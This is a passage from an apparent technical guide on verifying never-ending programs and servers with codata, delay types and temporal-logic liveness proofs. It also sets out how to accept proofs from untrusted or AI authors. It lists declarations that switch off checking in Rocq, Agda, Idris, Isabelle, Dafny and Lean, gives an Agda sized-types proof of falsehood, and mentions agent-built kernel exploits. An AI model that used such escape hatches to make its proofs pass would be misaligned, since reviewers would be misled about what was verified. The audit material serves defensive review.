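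The class can express every computable stream, because any such stream can be written as `B n = t n :: B (n+1)`, where `t` computes the element at position n. This form passes the counting test immediately, but the class also requires `t` to terminate, and deciding whether an arbitrary `t` does so is the hard problem from the beginning of the section. The step function of a server built with `unfold` must also terminate, which raises the same problem.

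### Programs that may never answer

A programmer who can't convince the checker that a computation finishes can still write it with a more modest type. Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, introduced the delay type for this purpose. A value of type `Delay A` consists of silent steps (`Tau`) that may or may not end in a result (`Ret`), as in this open-ended search:

```
search p n = Ret n                   if n passes the test p
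           = Tau (search p (n+1))    otherwise
```

The `Tau` keeps the recursive call guarded, even if no number passes the test.

Capretta shows that every function a Turing machine can compute, including those with no result for some inputs, has a version of this kind. The version reaches `Ret y` if and only if the original function returns y. Even the missing stream d can be written as a stream of delayed numbers. Every number would arrive, but no accepted program could turn them into a stream of plain numbers.

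If the type A had a special value for "no result", a program could solve the halting problem by checking for that value. With the delay type, a program can only look through finitely many silent steps, and after a million of them a result may still be coming. For the same reason, one can't prove in Capretta's type theory that every delayed value either returns or runs forever, since a proof would be a program that determines which. One can prove the weaker statement that a value which never returns runs forever.

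McBride's construction separates writing a recursive program from deciding how to run it. The program treats each recursive call as a request, much as an interaction tree treats input. `!! x` is a finished result, and `s ?? k` asks for the function's value at s and continues as `k` applied to the answer. A Turing machine takes two lines, where `next s` is the machine's configuration one step after s:

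```
halting s = !! s                      if the machine has halted in s
          = next s ?? (λ r → !! r)    otherwise
```

There is no recursion here for a checker to object to. The definition explains how to expand one call, and a separate function decides what to do with the requests. McBride gives three ways to handle them:

- With a fixed supply of fuel, the program expands a limited number of calls and then returns either a result or a report that it ran out.
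- With the delay type, each request becomes a silent step, and the program runs for as long as someone is willing to wait.
- With a proof that the chain of requests ends for every input, the program becomes an ordinary total function. The proof carries no information needed at run time, so the compiled code can be the same as for the plain recursive definition.

The third option is useful for definitions that terminate for reasons the checker can't see. McBride's example is a roundabout way of returning its own argument:

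```
fusc 0     = 0
fusc (n+1) = 1 + fusc (fusc n)
```

Agda rejects this because the outer call's argument is the result of another call, and nothing in the code shows that this result is smaller than n + 1. A proof that `fusc n` returns n would supply the missing fact. The library module *Data.Recursion.Free*, based on McBride's paper, makes the method available in Idris and passes the totality check.

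A program that uses fuel or the delay type can still pass the checker, but passing no longer guarantees an answer. Whoever decides which programs to accept should therefore specify the required type in advance. If the program's author can choose the type, a server whose replies have type `Delay Reply` will pass even if it never answers.

### When two streams are the same

A checker for a dependently typed language must also decide whether two expressions are equal. Types in such a language can contain programs, so a programmer may supply a proof about one stream where the type requires a proof about another.

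Under the natural definition, two streams are equal if they have the same element at every position. If two productive streams differ, comparing them element by element eventually finds a difference, but no finite number of comparisons can confirm that they are equal. *Automatic Sequences and Zip-Specifications* (2012) shows that this equality is undecidable even for a restricted class of productive streams. Checkers therefore use a stricter equality, under which two streams are equal if their programs simplify to the same expression. Programmers often find this too strict and would at least like every stream `s` to equal `head s :: tail s`.

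Berger and Setzer (2018), in *Undecidability of Equality for Codata Types*, prove that no decidable equality has even this property in a language with the usual forms of corecursion. For each machine e, they define a stream `watch e` that produces 0s while e runs. If e halts with result k, the stream continues as `const k`, which repeats k forever.

Suppose e halts with the result 0. Then `watch e` is a finite number of 0s followed by `const 0`. The desired property makes `0 :: const 0` equal to `const 0`, so removing the leading 0s one at a time shows that `watch e` equals `const 0`. If e halts with the result 1, a 1 eventually appears in `watch e`, so the two streams are unequal.

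A decidable equality would therefore give an algorithm that always answers and distinguishes machines that halt with 0 from machines that halt with 1. It could answer either way for machines that never halt. No such algorithm exists, because a machine could run it on its own code and then halt with the opposite result.

This causes trouble for definitions that begin with a pattern such as `f (x :: s)`, because, taken literally, the pattern assumes that every stream equals one of the form `x :: s`. In Coq and early versions of Agda, pattern matching on codata meant that an expression could lose its type when the program took a step. Languages with simpler types don't have this problem, since their checkers never need to compare programs. Agda's remedy is to define a stream by what one observes of it:

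```
head (from n) = n
tail (from n) = from (n+1)
```

A stream unfolds only when a program takes its head or tail, and the checker never has to treat a stream as equal to its own expansion. Programmers can still prove by coinduction that two streams have the same elements, but they have to supply that proof wherever they use one stream in place of the other.

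## Choosing a proof language and forbidding its unchecked declarations

Someone who wants a machine to check a never-ending program has six main languages to choose from. Rocq, Agda, Isabelle and Lean are proof assistants, and Idris 2 is a programming language with dependent types. Dafny looks more like an ordinary imperative language, and its verifier passes the proof work to an automatic solver. In late 2026 they compare as follows:

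| Language | Codata types | Coinductive predicates | Productivity check | Runnable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | Yes | Yes | Guardedness | Via OCaml or Haskell |
| Agda | Yes | Yes, as codata types | Guardedness, or sized types outside safe mode | Via Haskell or JavaScript |
| Idris 2 | Yes | Yes, as codata types | Guardedness, within the totality check | Via Scheme |
| Isabelle | Yes | Yes | Guardedness, extended by proofs about friends | Via ML, Haskell or Scala |
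| Dafny | Yes | Yes | Guardedness | Via C#, Java, Go and others |
| Lean | Only through packages | Yes, since version 4.25.0 | None built in | Via C |

A step function is an ordinary terminating function, so a server built around one can be written in any of the six languages. Codata matters for programs that use streams or interaction trees directly, and Rocq and Agda are the most natural choices for those programs.

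The other languages have drawbacks for deciding which programs to accept. Idris 2 is pleasant for writing programs that run, but it has long allowed the type of all types to contain itself, which leads to a contradiction. Accepting a Dafny program means trusting a large verifier and its solver, because no small kernel rechecks their work. Isabelle has a small kernel, but its code generator guarantees only that any result the generated program returns is correct, not that it returns one.

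### Lean without codata

A reviewer of AI-written work will often receive Lean code, whatever the language's drawbacks. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code.

Lean gained coinductive predicates in November 2025. The release notes, *Lean 4.25.0 (2025-11-14)*, introduce the keyword with an example like this one:

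```
coinductive RunsForever (step : State → State → Prop) : State → Prop where
  | next : step a b → RunsForever step b → RunsForever step a
```

`RunsForever step s` means that an endless sequence of moves starts at `s`. Lean generates a coinduction principle from this definition, the same one used to prove that the machine alternating between *idle* and *busy* runs forever.

Wojciech Różowski implemented coinductive predicates in Lean by having it translate each definition into the greatest fixed point of a monotone rule, so the kernel did not have to change (*Core support for coinductive predicates*, 2025). The method works only for propositions. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* chapter gives the example of an infinite product of types, which Lean rejects because it is not a proposition. The same chapter still states that Lean's type theory does not support coinductive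 types directly.

According to the release notes *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, those versions do not add codata either. New versions appear roughly monthly, and the release list in *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)* shows that 4.36.0 came out two days earlier, so Lean's support for codata is worth rechecking.

The simplest substitute for a stream is a function from the natural numbers, which gives the element at each position. `ones` becomes the function that always returns 1, and the tail of s is the function that takes n to s (n+1). Lean's termination check then serves as a productivity check, since a stream is productive if the function returns for every n. But a function stores nothing between calls. If a stream of running totals recomputes each total from the start, reading its first 1,000 elements takes about 500,000 additions instead of 1,000. A step function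 avoids this by keeping the total in its state.

For recursive functions that may not terminate, Lean offers `partial_fixpoint`:

```
def search (p : Nat → Bool) (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if p n then some n else search p (n+1)
partial_fixpoint
```

A value of type `Option Nat` is either `some n` or `none`. Lean accepts this definition without a termination proof because it can show that some function satisfies the equation. If no number passes the test, that function returns `none`, but the compiled code searches forever because it runs the definition as written, as the Lean Language Reference's *Partial Fixpoint Recursion* explains.

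This is dangerous for a server. Suppose the server replies "not found" whenever `search` returns `none`. One can prove in Lean that the server replies to every request, but the compiled server will still hang on the first request for which no number passes the test, because the proof is about a mathematical function that the program does not compute.

Unless a function returns a type like `Option`, `partial_fixpoint` requires the recursive call to be the last thing the function does, so Lean rejects both `loop n = 1 + loop n` and the nested call in `fusc`.

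Two packages construct codata from the types Lean already has. QPFTypes began as Alex Keizer's master's thesis, *Implementing a definitional (co)datatype package in Lean 4* (Keizer, 2023). The package adds a `codata` command that compiles a definition into a quotient of a polynomial functor. A polynomial functor describes a type by its possible shapes and the places for data in each shape. The quotient treats some of the results as equal, as unordered collections require. In the forum thread *Formalizing liveness properties with coinduction* (Ioannidis, 2026), Chris Henson advised in February 2026 against making Lean's computer science library depend on QPFTypes, which carried the disclaimer "not at all ready for serious use".

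The newer package, Reservoir's *Coinductive*, dates from March 2026 and includes interaction trees. It represents an infinite object as a sequence of finite approximations, each agreeing with the ones before it, much like the stages used to define ▷. Recursive definitions use `partial_fixpoint`, so they don't have to be productive. In the package's stream example, the least defined stream is the empty one, so a `filter` that searches forever is equal, in the logic, to a stream that has ended. The package is still in early development, and even a finished version would let a reviewer reason about infinite objects but wouldn't prove that the running program produces them.

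I would therefore write a Lean server as a step function and keep `partial_fixpoint` out of any code that runs.

### When evaluation changes a type

If Lean's kernel ever gains codata, Różowski expects definitions by observation instead of by constructors. Rocq and Agda both started with constructors and ran into trouble. This example uses the notation of the earlier sections:

```
ones = 1 :: ones

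copy : Stream → Stream
copy (x :: t) = x :: t

same : (s : Stream) → s = copy s
same (x :: t) = refl
```

`refl` proves a = b whenever a and b simplify to the same expression. In the last line, `copy` returns what it received, so the checker accepts `refl`.

The expression `same ones` has type `ones = copy ones`. Since `copy` inspects its argument, the checker unfolds `ones` once and simplifies the type to `ones = 1 :: ones`. Evaluating `same ones` also unfolds `ones` once and returns `refl`, but this step does not preserve the type. `refl` does not have type `ones = 1 :: ones`, because the checker unfolds a stream only when a pattern match inspects it, and nothing inspects the `ones` on the left.

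Evaluation is supposed to preserve types, a property called subject reduction. Nobody is known to have derived a contradiction from the failure of subject reduction here, but it means that simplifying a correct proof can produce one that the checker rejects. Berger and Setzer proved that no decidable equality can make every stream equal to its own unfolding, which would be the obvious repair.

The repair that works is to define streams by observation, with equations called copatterns. Three of them replace `toggle = 1 :: 0 :: toggle`:

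```
head toggle        = 1
head (tail toggle) = 0
tail (tail toggle) = toggle
```

Berger and Setzer show that every guarded definition translates into this form and back, so the programmer can still define the same streams. But `same` has no counterpart in this style, because it needs a pattern `x :: t`. This design followed two earlier attempts in Agda. One of them did not allow the result type of a match to depend on the stream, which Berger and Setzer describe as a severe restriction.

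In Rocq, the programmer switches on primitive projections and declares a stream as a record with two fields:

```
CoInductive Stream : Set := Seq { hd : nat; tl : Stream }.
```

The Rocq Prover manual has recommended the record style since version 8.9, but Rocq still accepts the constructor style, so a reviewer should check which one a program uses. With the record style, however, one can no longer prove that a stream `s` equals `Seq (hd s) (tl s)`. The manual offers this equation as an axiom that keeps the logic consistent, but the axiom will appear in the audit of every proof that uses it.

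### Sized types that prove a falsehood

Agda's sized types have a worse problem, because they allow a proof of anything. The type `Size< i` contains the sizes smaller than i, and Agda has a largest size, ∞, for finished objects. The tail of a finished stream is also finished, so Agda counts ∞ as smaller than itself. That is convenient for streams, but a few lines turn it into a contradiction:

```
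data _<_ : Size → Size → Set where
  lt : ∀ i → (j : Size< i) → j < i

data Acc (i : Size) : Set where
  acc : (∀ {j} → j < i → Acc j) → Acc i

grounded : ∀ i → Acc i
grounded i = acc (λ { (lt .i j) → grounded j })

absurd : Acc ∞ → Empty
absurd (acc f) = absurd (f (lt ∞ ∞))
```

A value of type `Acc i` is a proof that every descending chain of sizes from i ends. `grounded` proves this for every size, and Agda accepts the recursion because j is smaller than i. `absurd` takes such a proof for ∞, uses ∞ < ∞ to extract another proof for ∞ from it, and calls itself on that proof. Agda accepts this too, because the new argument is part of the old one. So `absurd (grounded ∞)` has type `Empty`, which should have no values, and any theorem follows from a value of that type.

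Agda's safe mode, the option `--safe`, has refused sized types since version 2.6.2. Guardedness remains available there.

### Bugs in the kernel

The trouble with sized types lies in the rules themselves, but a checker can also implement sound rules incorrectly. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to an argument that disappeared before the kernel had checked its type. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, also accepted the proof, because an unrelated bug in the week-old version in use let it through.

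In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as evidence against separately checkable proofs and wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Such cases appeared soon afterwards. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 describe three more ways to prove a falsehood, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using internal models. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from one of them, and nanoda catches both, but it accepted the false proof from another of the three. A second checker is worth running, but agreement between two checkers does not guarantee that a proof is correct.

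All three faults need deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to someone checking an untrusted author's work. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, has a proof of consistency. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) credits that proof to Claude, working under close human supervision.

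### Declarations that switch checking off

An author rarely needs a kernel bug, since every one of these languages has legitimate ways to skip a check. The table lists the main ones, with the setting or command that exposes them:

| Language | Declarations to look for | What exposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Axiom`, `Parameter`, `Admitted`; `bypass_check` for guardedness, positivity or universes; `Unset Guard Checking` | `Print Assumptions` |
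| Agda | `postulate`; the pragmas `TERMINATING`, `NON_TERMINATING` and `NO_POSITIVITY_CHECK`; `--type-in-type` | `--safe` rejects them |
| Idris 2 | `partial`, `covering`, `assert_total`, `assert_smaller`, `believe_me`, `%foreign` | `%default total` for functions with no annotation; a text search for the rest |
| Isabelle | `sorry`, oracles, `axiomatization` | `thm_oracles` for the first two; a text search for axioms |
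| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}`, `decreases *` | `dafny audit`, plus a text search |
| Lean | `sorry`, `axiom`, `native_decide`; `partial`, `partial_fixpoint`, `unsafe`, `implemented_by`, `extern` | `#print axioms` for the first three; a search for the rest |

Agda's safe mode is the easiest to enforce, because a safe module may import only safe modules. The driver loop has to go in a separate module, since the standard library's `run` carries a `NON_TERMINATING` pragma. Idris is harder to audit because `assert_total` makes the checker accept an expression as total without proof, and a function that uses it still counts as total.

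Lean's `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem or program depends on, but it doesn't show whether the compiled code terminates, so its output is easy to misread. When a function is marked `partial`, the kernel has access only to its type. That type must have at least one value, because otherwise a function that loops forever could be used as a value of an empty type. One can prove almost nothing about a `partial` function, which at least avoids false assurance. `implemented_by` is riskier because it replaces the compiled version of a function, while every theorem is still about the original.

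A rule that forbids all axioms is too strict. The Rocq Prover manual gives a proof that 1 − 1 = 0 for machine integers, and `Print Assumptions` lists four items for it, including the integer type and subtraction. A new version of the proof language can also change the list for the same proof. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a three-line Lean file depends on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and also on a third, `Classical.choice`, in 4.36.0. All three are standard in Lean, so a sensible policy allows them by name and pins the Lean version.

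### An acceptance procedure

No audit command notices a theorem that is true but beside the point. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small Lean files, most of which appear to prove something false, such as 2 + 2 = 5. `#print axioms` exposes two of the tricks, and rechecking with a kernel exposes another that an ordinary build lets through. Three pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice them. The procedure therefore begins and ends with reading:

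1. Before asking for the program, write down its type and the theorems it must satisfy, and don't let the author change them or the definitions they use. For Lean, the tool comparator checks a submission against a trusted statement, and *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* recommends it for possibly dishonest proofs.
2. Fix the versions of the language and libraries, and build from source in a sandbox with the strictest settings. Lean files can run code while they compile, so the build itself is a risk.
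3. Run the audit command on every required theorem and on the function that the driver calls. Reject any assumption that is not on a short list of permitted names.
4. Search the submission and its dependencies for declarations that the audit command misses. In Lean, also reject new macros, since a macro can generate a forbidden declaration without its name appearing in the text.
5. Recheck the compiled result in a separate process, with `rocqchk` for Rocq or `lake check --paranoid` for Lean.
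6. Read the driver, and any foreign code or replacement implementations that it calls.

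## Proving what the program always does and what it eventually does

A server that passes a productivity check will keep producing output, but the output may be wrong, and the server may never get round to one of its clients. Take a scheduler that serves two clients, A and B. At each turn it learns which of them are waiting and chooses one:

```
greedy waiting = A         if A is waiting
               = B         if only B is waiting
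               = nobody    otherwise
```

`greedy` always returns, so unfolding it gives a productive server. But if A always has another request ready, B waits forever.

Ruling this out takes a theorem about the whole endless run. A safety property is a claim that nothing bad ever happens, such as that the server never sends a wrong total. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as that B gets a turn. A finite log can reveal that a server has violated a safety property, but it can't show that B will never get a turn, because the turn might come just after the log ends. A deadline is therefore a safety property, because if B must get a turn within two turns, a log of two turns can reveal the violation.

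### Always and eventually as fixed points

The least and greatest fixed points that underlie induction and coinduction also define "eventually" and "always". Take any system with states and moves between them. Let `next X` be the set of states that have at least one move and whose moves all lead into X. With μ for the least fixed point and ν for the greatest, and P for the set of states with some property:

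```
always P           = νX. P ∧ next X
eventually P       = μX. P ∨ next X
again and again P  = νX. (eventually P) ∧ next X
```

Under the first definition, P always holds if it holds now and always holds after every possible move. Under the second, P eventually holds if it holds now or eventually holds after every possible move. The third puts the second inside the first, so at every point of the run, P holds either then or later.

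*Structural Temporal Logic for Mechanized Program Verification* (Ioannidis, Zakowski and colleagues, 2024) uses definitions like these in Ticl, a logic for programs in Rocq. Ticl also requires that the program can make at least one move. Without that condition, a stuck program would satisfy every claim about all its next states, because it has none.

To see the definitions at work, compare `greedy` with a scheduler that remembers which client has priority:

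```
alternate (first, waiting)
    = (first, other first)     if first is waiting
    = (other first, first)     if only the other client is waiting
    = (nobody, first)          otherwise
```

The first component of the result is the client to serve, and the second is the client with priority at the next turn. Suppose both clients are always waiting, and let P be "the scheduler serves B at this turn". `alternate` then moves back and forth between two states.

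We compute `eventually P` by starting from the empty set. The first round adds the state in which B has priority, since the scheduler serves B there. The second round adds the state in which A has priority, since its only move leads to the state just added. Both states are now in the set, so the greatest fixed point keeps both, and the scheduler serves B infinitely often.

`greedy` has a single state, in which it serves A and returns to the same state. The first round adds nothing, so `eventually P` is empty.

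If we had used the greatest fixed point for "eventually", we would have started from all states and removed those that fail. The single state of `greedy` would have stayed in the set, because its only move leads back to itself. We would then have wrongly concluded that `greedy` eventually gives B a turn, when it postpones that turn forever.

### A safety proof

Suppose the total in the counter server must never exceed 100, and the programmer stores the remaining room next to the total:

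```
capped (n, room) (add k) = (n + k, room - k)    if k ≤ room
                         = (n, room)            otherwise
capped (n, room) reset   = (0, 100)
```

The server starts at (0, 100) and replies to each request with the new total. To prove by coinduction that the total is always at most 100, we need a set of states that contains the starting state, contains only states whose total is at most 100, and has no move that leaves it.

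The obvious candidate, all states with n ≤ 100, doesn't work. It contains (90, 50), and from there `add 50` leads to a total of 140. The server never reaches (90, 50), but the proof has to cover every state in the chosen set. A smaller set works, namely the states in which n + room = 100:

- The starting state is in it, because 0 + 100 = 100.
- Every state in it has n ≤ 100, because `room` is a natural number.
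- An accepted `add k` gives (n + k) + (room − k) = 100, a refused one changes nothing, and `reset` gives 0 + 100.

Programmers call such a set an invariant. Checking these three conditions is routine, and automatic solvers can often do it. Finding the right set is usually harder, because the set has to capture why the program works.

### Two servers that behave alike

Sometimes the clearest specification of a server is a second, simpler server. Suppose someone replaces the original counter by one that keeps a log of everything added since the last reset:

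```
logStep (log, add k) = (sum (k :: log), k :: log)
logStep (log, reset) = (0, [])
```

A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two servers in which related states give the same reply to every request and then move to related states. Here we relate the total n to every log whose sum is n. The starting states are related, since the empty log has sum 0. After `add k`, both servers reply n + k, which is both the new total and the sum of the longer log. After `reset`, both reply 0 and return to their starting states. So the two servers send the same replies forever, although the second uses more memory with every addition.

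Interaction trees make the comparison harder because they record silent steps as `Tau` nodes. A tree for the log server might have one `Tau` node for each entry the server adds up. After `add 5` and `add 2`, the next node in the counter's tree is the request `Send 7`, while the log server's tree has two `Tau` nodes before that request. The trees differ node by node, but the client receives the same messages.

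Equivalence up to silent steps allows a proof to skip `Tau` nodes on one side, provided that it skips only finitely many before it matches a node on both sides. The skipping is again a least fixed point inside a greatest one, which is the matching. Without the finite limit, a proof could skip forever through `spin`, the tree that consists only of silent steps, and never compare anything, so `spin` would be equivalent to every tree. A `Tau` on both sides counts as a match, so `spin` is still equivalent to itself.

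Ioannidis and colleagues prove that two programs equivalent in this sense satisfy the same Ticl formulas, so a temporal property proved for the simple counter also holds for the log server.

### Why Paco replaced guarded proofs

So far, we had to define the whole set or relation before starting the proof. That is easy for two counters, but the relation can quickly become unwieldy. In *The Power of Parameterization in Coinductive Proof*, Hur, Neis and colleagues compare two short programs that read numbers, keep a running sum and print it doubled. The programs obviously do the same thing, yet the relation needs 16 cases, including one for just before the output, one for just after it and one for just before the input. A proof about one pass of a verified compiler needed 69 cases.

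Rocq's built-in method avoids this by letting the user assume the goal and continue. It then applies the guardedness test to the finished proof, so it can reject a proof late, as Chlipala's examples showed. Hur and colleagues make the more basic complaint that when a proof combines two lemmas that depend on each other, Rocq must inspect both lemmas' proofs to decide whether the combination is sound, so users can't develop the two lemmas separately. The test is also slow and works badly with automatic tactics.

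Their library, Paco, moves the guardedness condition into the statement that the user is proving. For a rule F, it defines

```
G(X) = νY. F(X ∪ Y)
```

where X holds what the proof has assumed so far. Take the machine that moves from *idle* to *busy* and back, and let F(X) be the states that have a move into X. Then G(X) contains the states that can run forever, together with those that can reach a state in X after at least one move. The proof that *idle* runs forever goes like this:

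```
idle ∈ G({})                    the goal
idle ∈ G({idle})                assume the goal
busy ∈ {idle} ∪ G({idle})       follow the move from idle
busy ∈ G({idle})                busy is not idle
idle ∈ {idle} ∪ G({idle})       follow the move from busy
```

The last line is true because *idle* is in {*idle*}. The second line can't be finished this way because it requires membership in G({*idle*}), not {*idle*}. We can use the assumption only after a move. We didn't have to name the set {*idle*, *busy*} in advance because we found *busy* during the proof.

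A lemma about G states which assumptions it uses and that it uses them only after a move, so other proofs can apply it without depending on how it was proved. One can prove two functions correct separately, assuming in each proof that the other function is correct, and then combine the results with a general rule. All this is an ordinary Rocq library with its own proofs, so a gatekeeper that trusts Rocq's kernel doesn't have to trust anything new.

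According to Yang and colleagues, the library for interaction trees is built on Paco. *Weak Bisimulation via Generalized Parameterized Coinduction* (Zakowski, He and colleagues, 2020) extended Paco to handle comparisons that skip silent steps. Ticl uses a different library, by Damien Pous, which also lets a proof replace a program with an equivalent one before returning to the proof's assumption.

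### Proving that B gets a turn

Coinduction alone is not enough to prove liveness, because "eventually" is a least fixed point. The usual method is to find a measure, a quantity that can't decrease forever but does decrease at every step until the required event happens.

In `alternate`, let the measure be 1 when A has priority and 0 when B has it. Assume that a client who is waiting keeps waiting until the scheduler serves it. If B is waiting, there are three cases:

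| Priority | Waiting | The scheduler serves | Measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B, and perhaps A | B | No longer needed |
| A | Only B | B | No longer needed |
| A | A and B | A | Falls from 1 to 0 |

Each turn either serves B or lowers the measure, and the measure can't go below 0, so B runs within two turns. This argument works from any state the scheduler may be in, so whenever B waits during the endless run, it eventually gets a turn.

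No such proof exists for `greedy`. If both clients are waiting, it serves A and returns to the same state, so no quantity that depends only on the state can have decreased.

When we computed `eventually P` as a least fixed point, the state with measure 0 entered the set in the first round and the state with measure 1 entered in the second. A measure gives in advance the round by which each state will have entered, so we don't have to compute the rounds. This is essential when there are infinitely many states.

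Ioannidis and colleagues use the same method for a scheduler with any number of threads. The scheduler repeatedly runs the thread at the front of a queue and then moves it to the back. The invariant is that thread x is somewhere in the queue, and the measure is its position. Each turn moves x one place forward, until it reaches the front.

### When the program does not choose

`alternate` controls which client is served next, but programs often don't. Suppose each client has its own thread, and the operating system chooses which thread runs next. Let `serveB` be the step in which B's thread handles B's request. The operating system might run A's thread a million times in a row, or forever, without any change in the program's state. Proving that `serveB` eventually happens therefore requires an assumption about how the operating system schedules threads.

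The standard assumption is weak fairness: if a step stays possible from some point on, the system eventually takes it. Leslie Lamport's temporal logic of actions has a rule for using it, called WF1. With P for "B is waiting" and Q for "B has received a reply", the rule reads:

```
1. Every step from a state with P leads to a state with P or Q.
2. The step serveB, taken from a state with P, leads to Q.
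3. In every state with P, the step serveB is possible.
4. The system treats serveB with weak fairness.
------------------------------------------------------------
Whenever P holds, Q holds at that point or later.
```

To see why the rule is sound, suppose B starts waiting and never receives a reply. B then keeps waiting forever by the first premise, so `serveB` stays possible by the third. Weak fairness means the system eventually takes `serveB`. B then receives a reply by the second premise, which contradicts the supposition.

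The first three premises concern single steps, so a checker can verify them without considering endless runs. The fourth is an assumption about the world outside the program, and the conclusion depends on it. The rule also gives no bound on the wait, so B may wait for any finite time, whereas `alternate` guaranteed two turns.

The third premise fails surprisingly often. Suppose both threads need the same lock, so that `serveB` is possible only while the lock is free. If A's thread keeps taking the lock and releasing it, `serveB` becomes possible again and again but never stays possible. Weak fairness then doesn't require the system to take `serveB`, and B may starve. Strong fairness, the assumption that the system eventually takes any step that becomes possible again and again, would be enough, but many ordinary locks don't provide it.

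The ticket protocol, a better lock, solves the problem. Each thread that wants to enter takes the next number, waits until a display shows that number, and advances the display when it leaves. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) proves that every waiting thread eventually enters, assuming the system runs every thread again and again.

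The proof turns this assumption into a measure. It adds an imaginary timer for each thread, which predicts the number of steps until the system next runs that thread. Fairness guarantees that the prediction is always finite. The proof then supposes that some thread x waits forever and builds a measure from four parts:

- The number of steps until x begins its endless wait.
- The number of tickets between the display and x's ticket.
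- Whether any thread currently holds the lock.
- The timer of the thread whose number is on the display.

The user supplies a measure with several parts, where a change in an earlier part counts for more than any change in a later one. An automatic solver checks that every step of the system lowers the measure. Because the measure can't keep falling forever, no thread can wait forever.

### Putting liveness in the type

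All these proofs come after the program. Cave, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Fair Reactive Programming*, put the liveness requirement in the type, so that an unfair scheduler doesn't type-check. Their language has a type former ○ for values that arrive at the next time step, much like the later modality ▷, but it keeps least and greatest fixed points apart:

```
□A    = νX. A × ○X          an A at every step
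◇A    = μX. A + ○X          an A, after finitely many steps
A U B = μX. B + (A × ○X)    finitely many As, then a B
```

For a scheduler they use this type:

```
Fair A B = νX. A U (B × ○(B U (A × ○X)))
```

A value of this type consists of finitely many As (perhaps none), then one or more Bs, then an A, after which the pattern starts again. The outer ν makes the run endless, and each `U` is a μ, so no stretch of As or Bs can go on forever. The type for stream processors that perform finitely many reads between outputs nests its fixed points in the same order.

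A scheduler of this type takes a stream of As and a stream of Bs and must choose from both infinitely often. No version of `greedy` has this type, because it would never reach the B. Cave and colleagues write two schedulers that type-check. The first alternates between the streams. The second serves one more A each round before it turns to B, so the waits for B have no fixed limit, but each is finite.

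The alternating scheduler's type guarantees infinitely many As and infinitely many Bs, but not a reply to every request. While the scheduler serves an A, it discards the B that arrives at the same step, and vice versa, so half of all requests get no answer. Cave and colleagues suggest that a client could send its request again. If the scheduler stored the unserved requests instead, the backlog could grow without limit.

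The guarantees also depend on the environment. A program of type ◇P → ◇Q delivers a Q if a P eventually arrives, but if the environment never sends a P, the program may wait forever. WF1 has the same kind of dependence, but here it is visible in the type.

### Why finite approximations are not enough

The language of Cave and colleagues leaves out `fix`, the operation on which guarded recursion with ▷ rests. With ○ in place of ▷, `fix` would allow this definition:

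```
never : ◇A
never = fix (λ x → Later x)
```

The constructor `Later` postpones the `A` by one step. `never` postpones it at every step, so the `A` doesn't arrive, although the type is supposed to guarantee that it will.

The stages behind ▷ explain what goes wrong. At stage 1, a value that arrives later is a dummy with no information, so "later" is an acceptable answer. At stage 2, "later, and then later" is acceptable for the same reason, and the pattern continues, so `never` has an acceptable approximation at every finite stage. Holding at every finite stage means only that nothing has gone wrong so far, which establishes safety but not that a value eventually arrives. The least and greatest fixed points coincide in such a system, so "eventually" no longer rules out `never`.

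Iris, a widely used Rocq framework for proving concurrent programs correct, has the same limitation because it interprets its statements at finite stages. In 2021, Simon Spies, Lennard Gäher and colleagues published Transfinite Iris, which extends the stages to infinite ordinals such as ω, as Møgelberg's model does. With finite stages, an endless program can satisfy the statement "for some n, the program finishes within n steps" by using a larger n at each stage. At stage ω, a single n must work for all earlier stages, and an endless program has no such n.

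Ordinals are also useful as measures. Suppose A may announce a batch of any size, which the scheduler finishes before it turns to B. No natural number is large enough to be the measure before the announcement, because A might announce a larger batch. The measure can instead start at the ordinal ω, which is larger than every natural number, and fall to the size of the batch when A announces it. From then on, the measure can be the number of remaining requests. Any decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so B still gets a turn.

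Transfinite Iris can prove that a program finishes. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that it can't prove that something happens again and again, because it has only one index. Proving such a property takes an induction inside a coinduction. The induction counts down to the next occurrence, and the coinduction lets the countdown restart after each one in a run that never ends.

### What people have proved of real systems

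In 2015 Chris Hawblitzel, Jon Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research published IronFleet, which consists of two distributed systems written and verified in Dafny. One copies a service across several machines so that the service survives failures, and the other is a key-value store. Each machine runs a short trusted loop that calls a verified handler forever. Dafny checks that the handler terminates and exempts only the loop from this check. The handler corresponds to a step function and the loop to its driver.

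IronFleet's proof also relies on fewer fairness assumptions. The handler takes its possible actions in rotation, as `alternate` does with clients. Each action is always possible, because it does nothing if its condition doesn't hold. The only assumption needed about scheduling within a machine is then that the loop keeps running. The main liveness theorem for the replicated service is that a client that keeps sending a request eventually receives a reply, if enough machines stay up and the network between them eventually delivers messages on time.

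In Anvil (2024), Xudong Sun, Wenjie Ma and colleagues verified controllers for Kubernetes, a system that runs software on clusters of machines. A user describes the desired state, for example three copies of a database, and a controller keeps comparing it with the actual state and making changes. They proved that if the description stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and always does from then on. This is an "always" inside an "eventually", the reverse nesting of "again and again". The second half matters because a controller could otherwise reach the right state and then disturb it.

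Controllers for three widely used programs (ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit) have been verified with Verus, a verifier for Rust. The proofs assume weak fairness and that crashes eventually stop. The theorem they establish would be false without the second assumption, because a controller that crashes often enough never completes its work.

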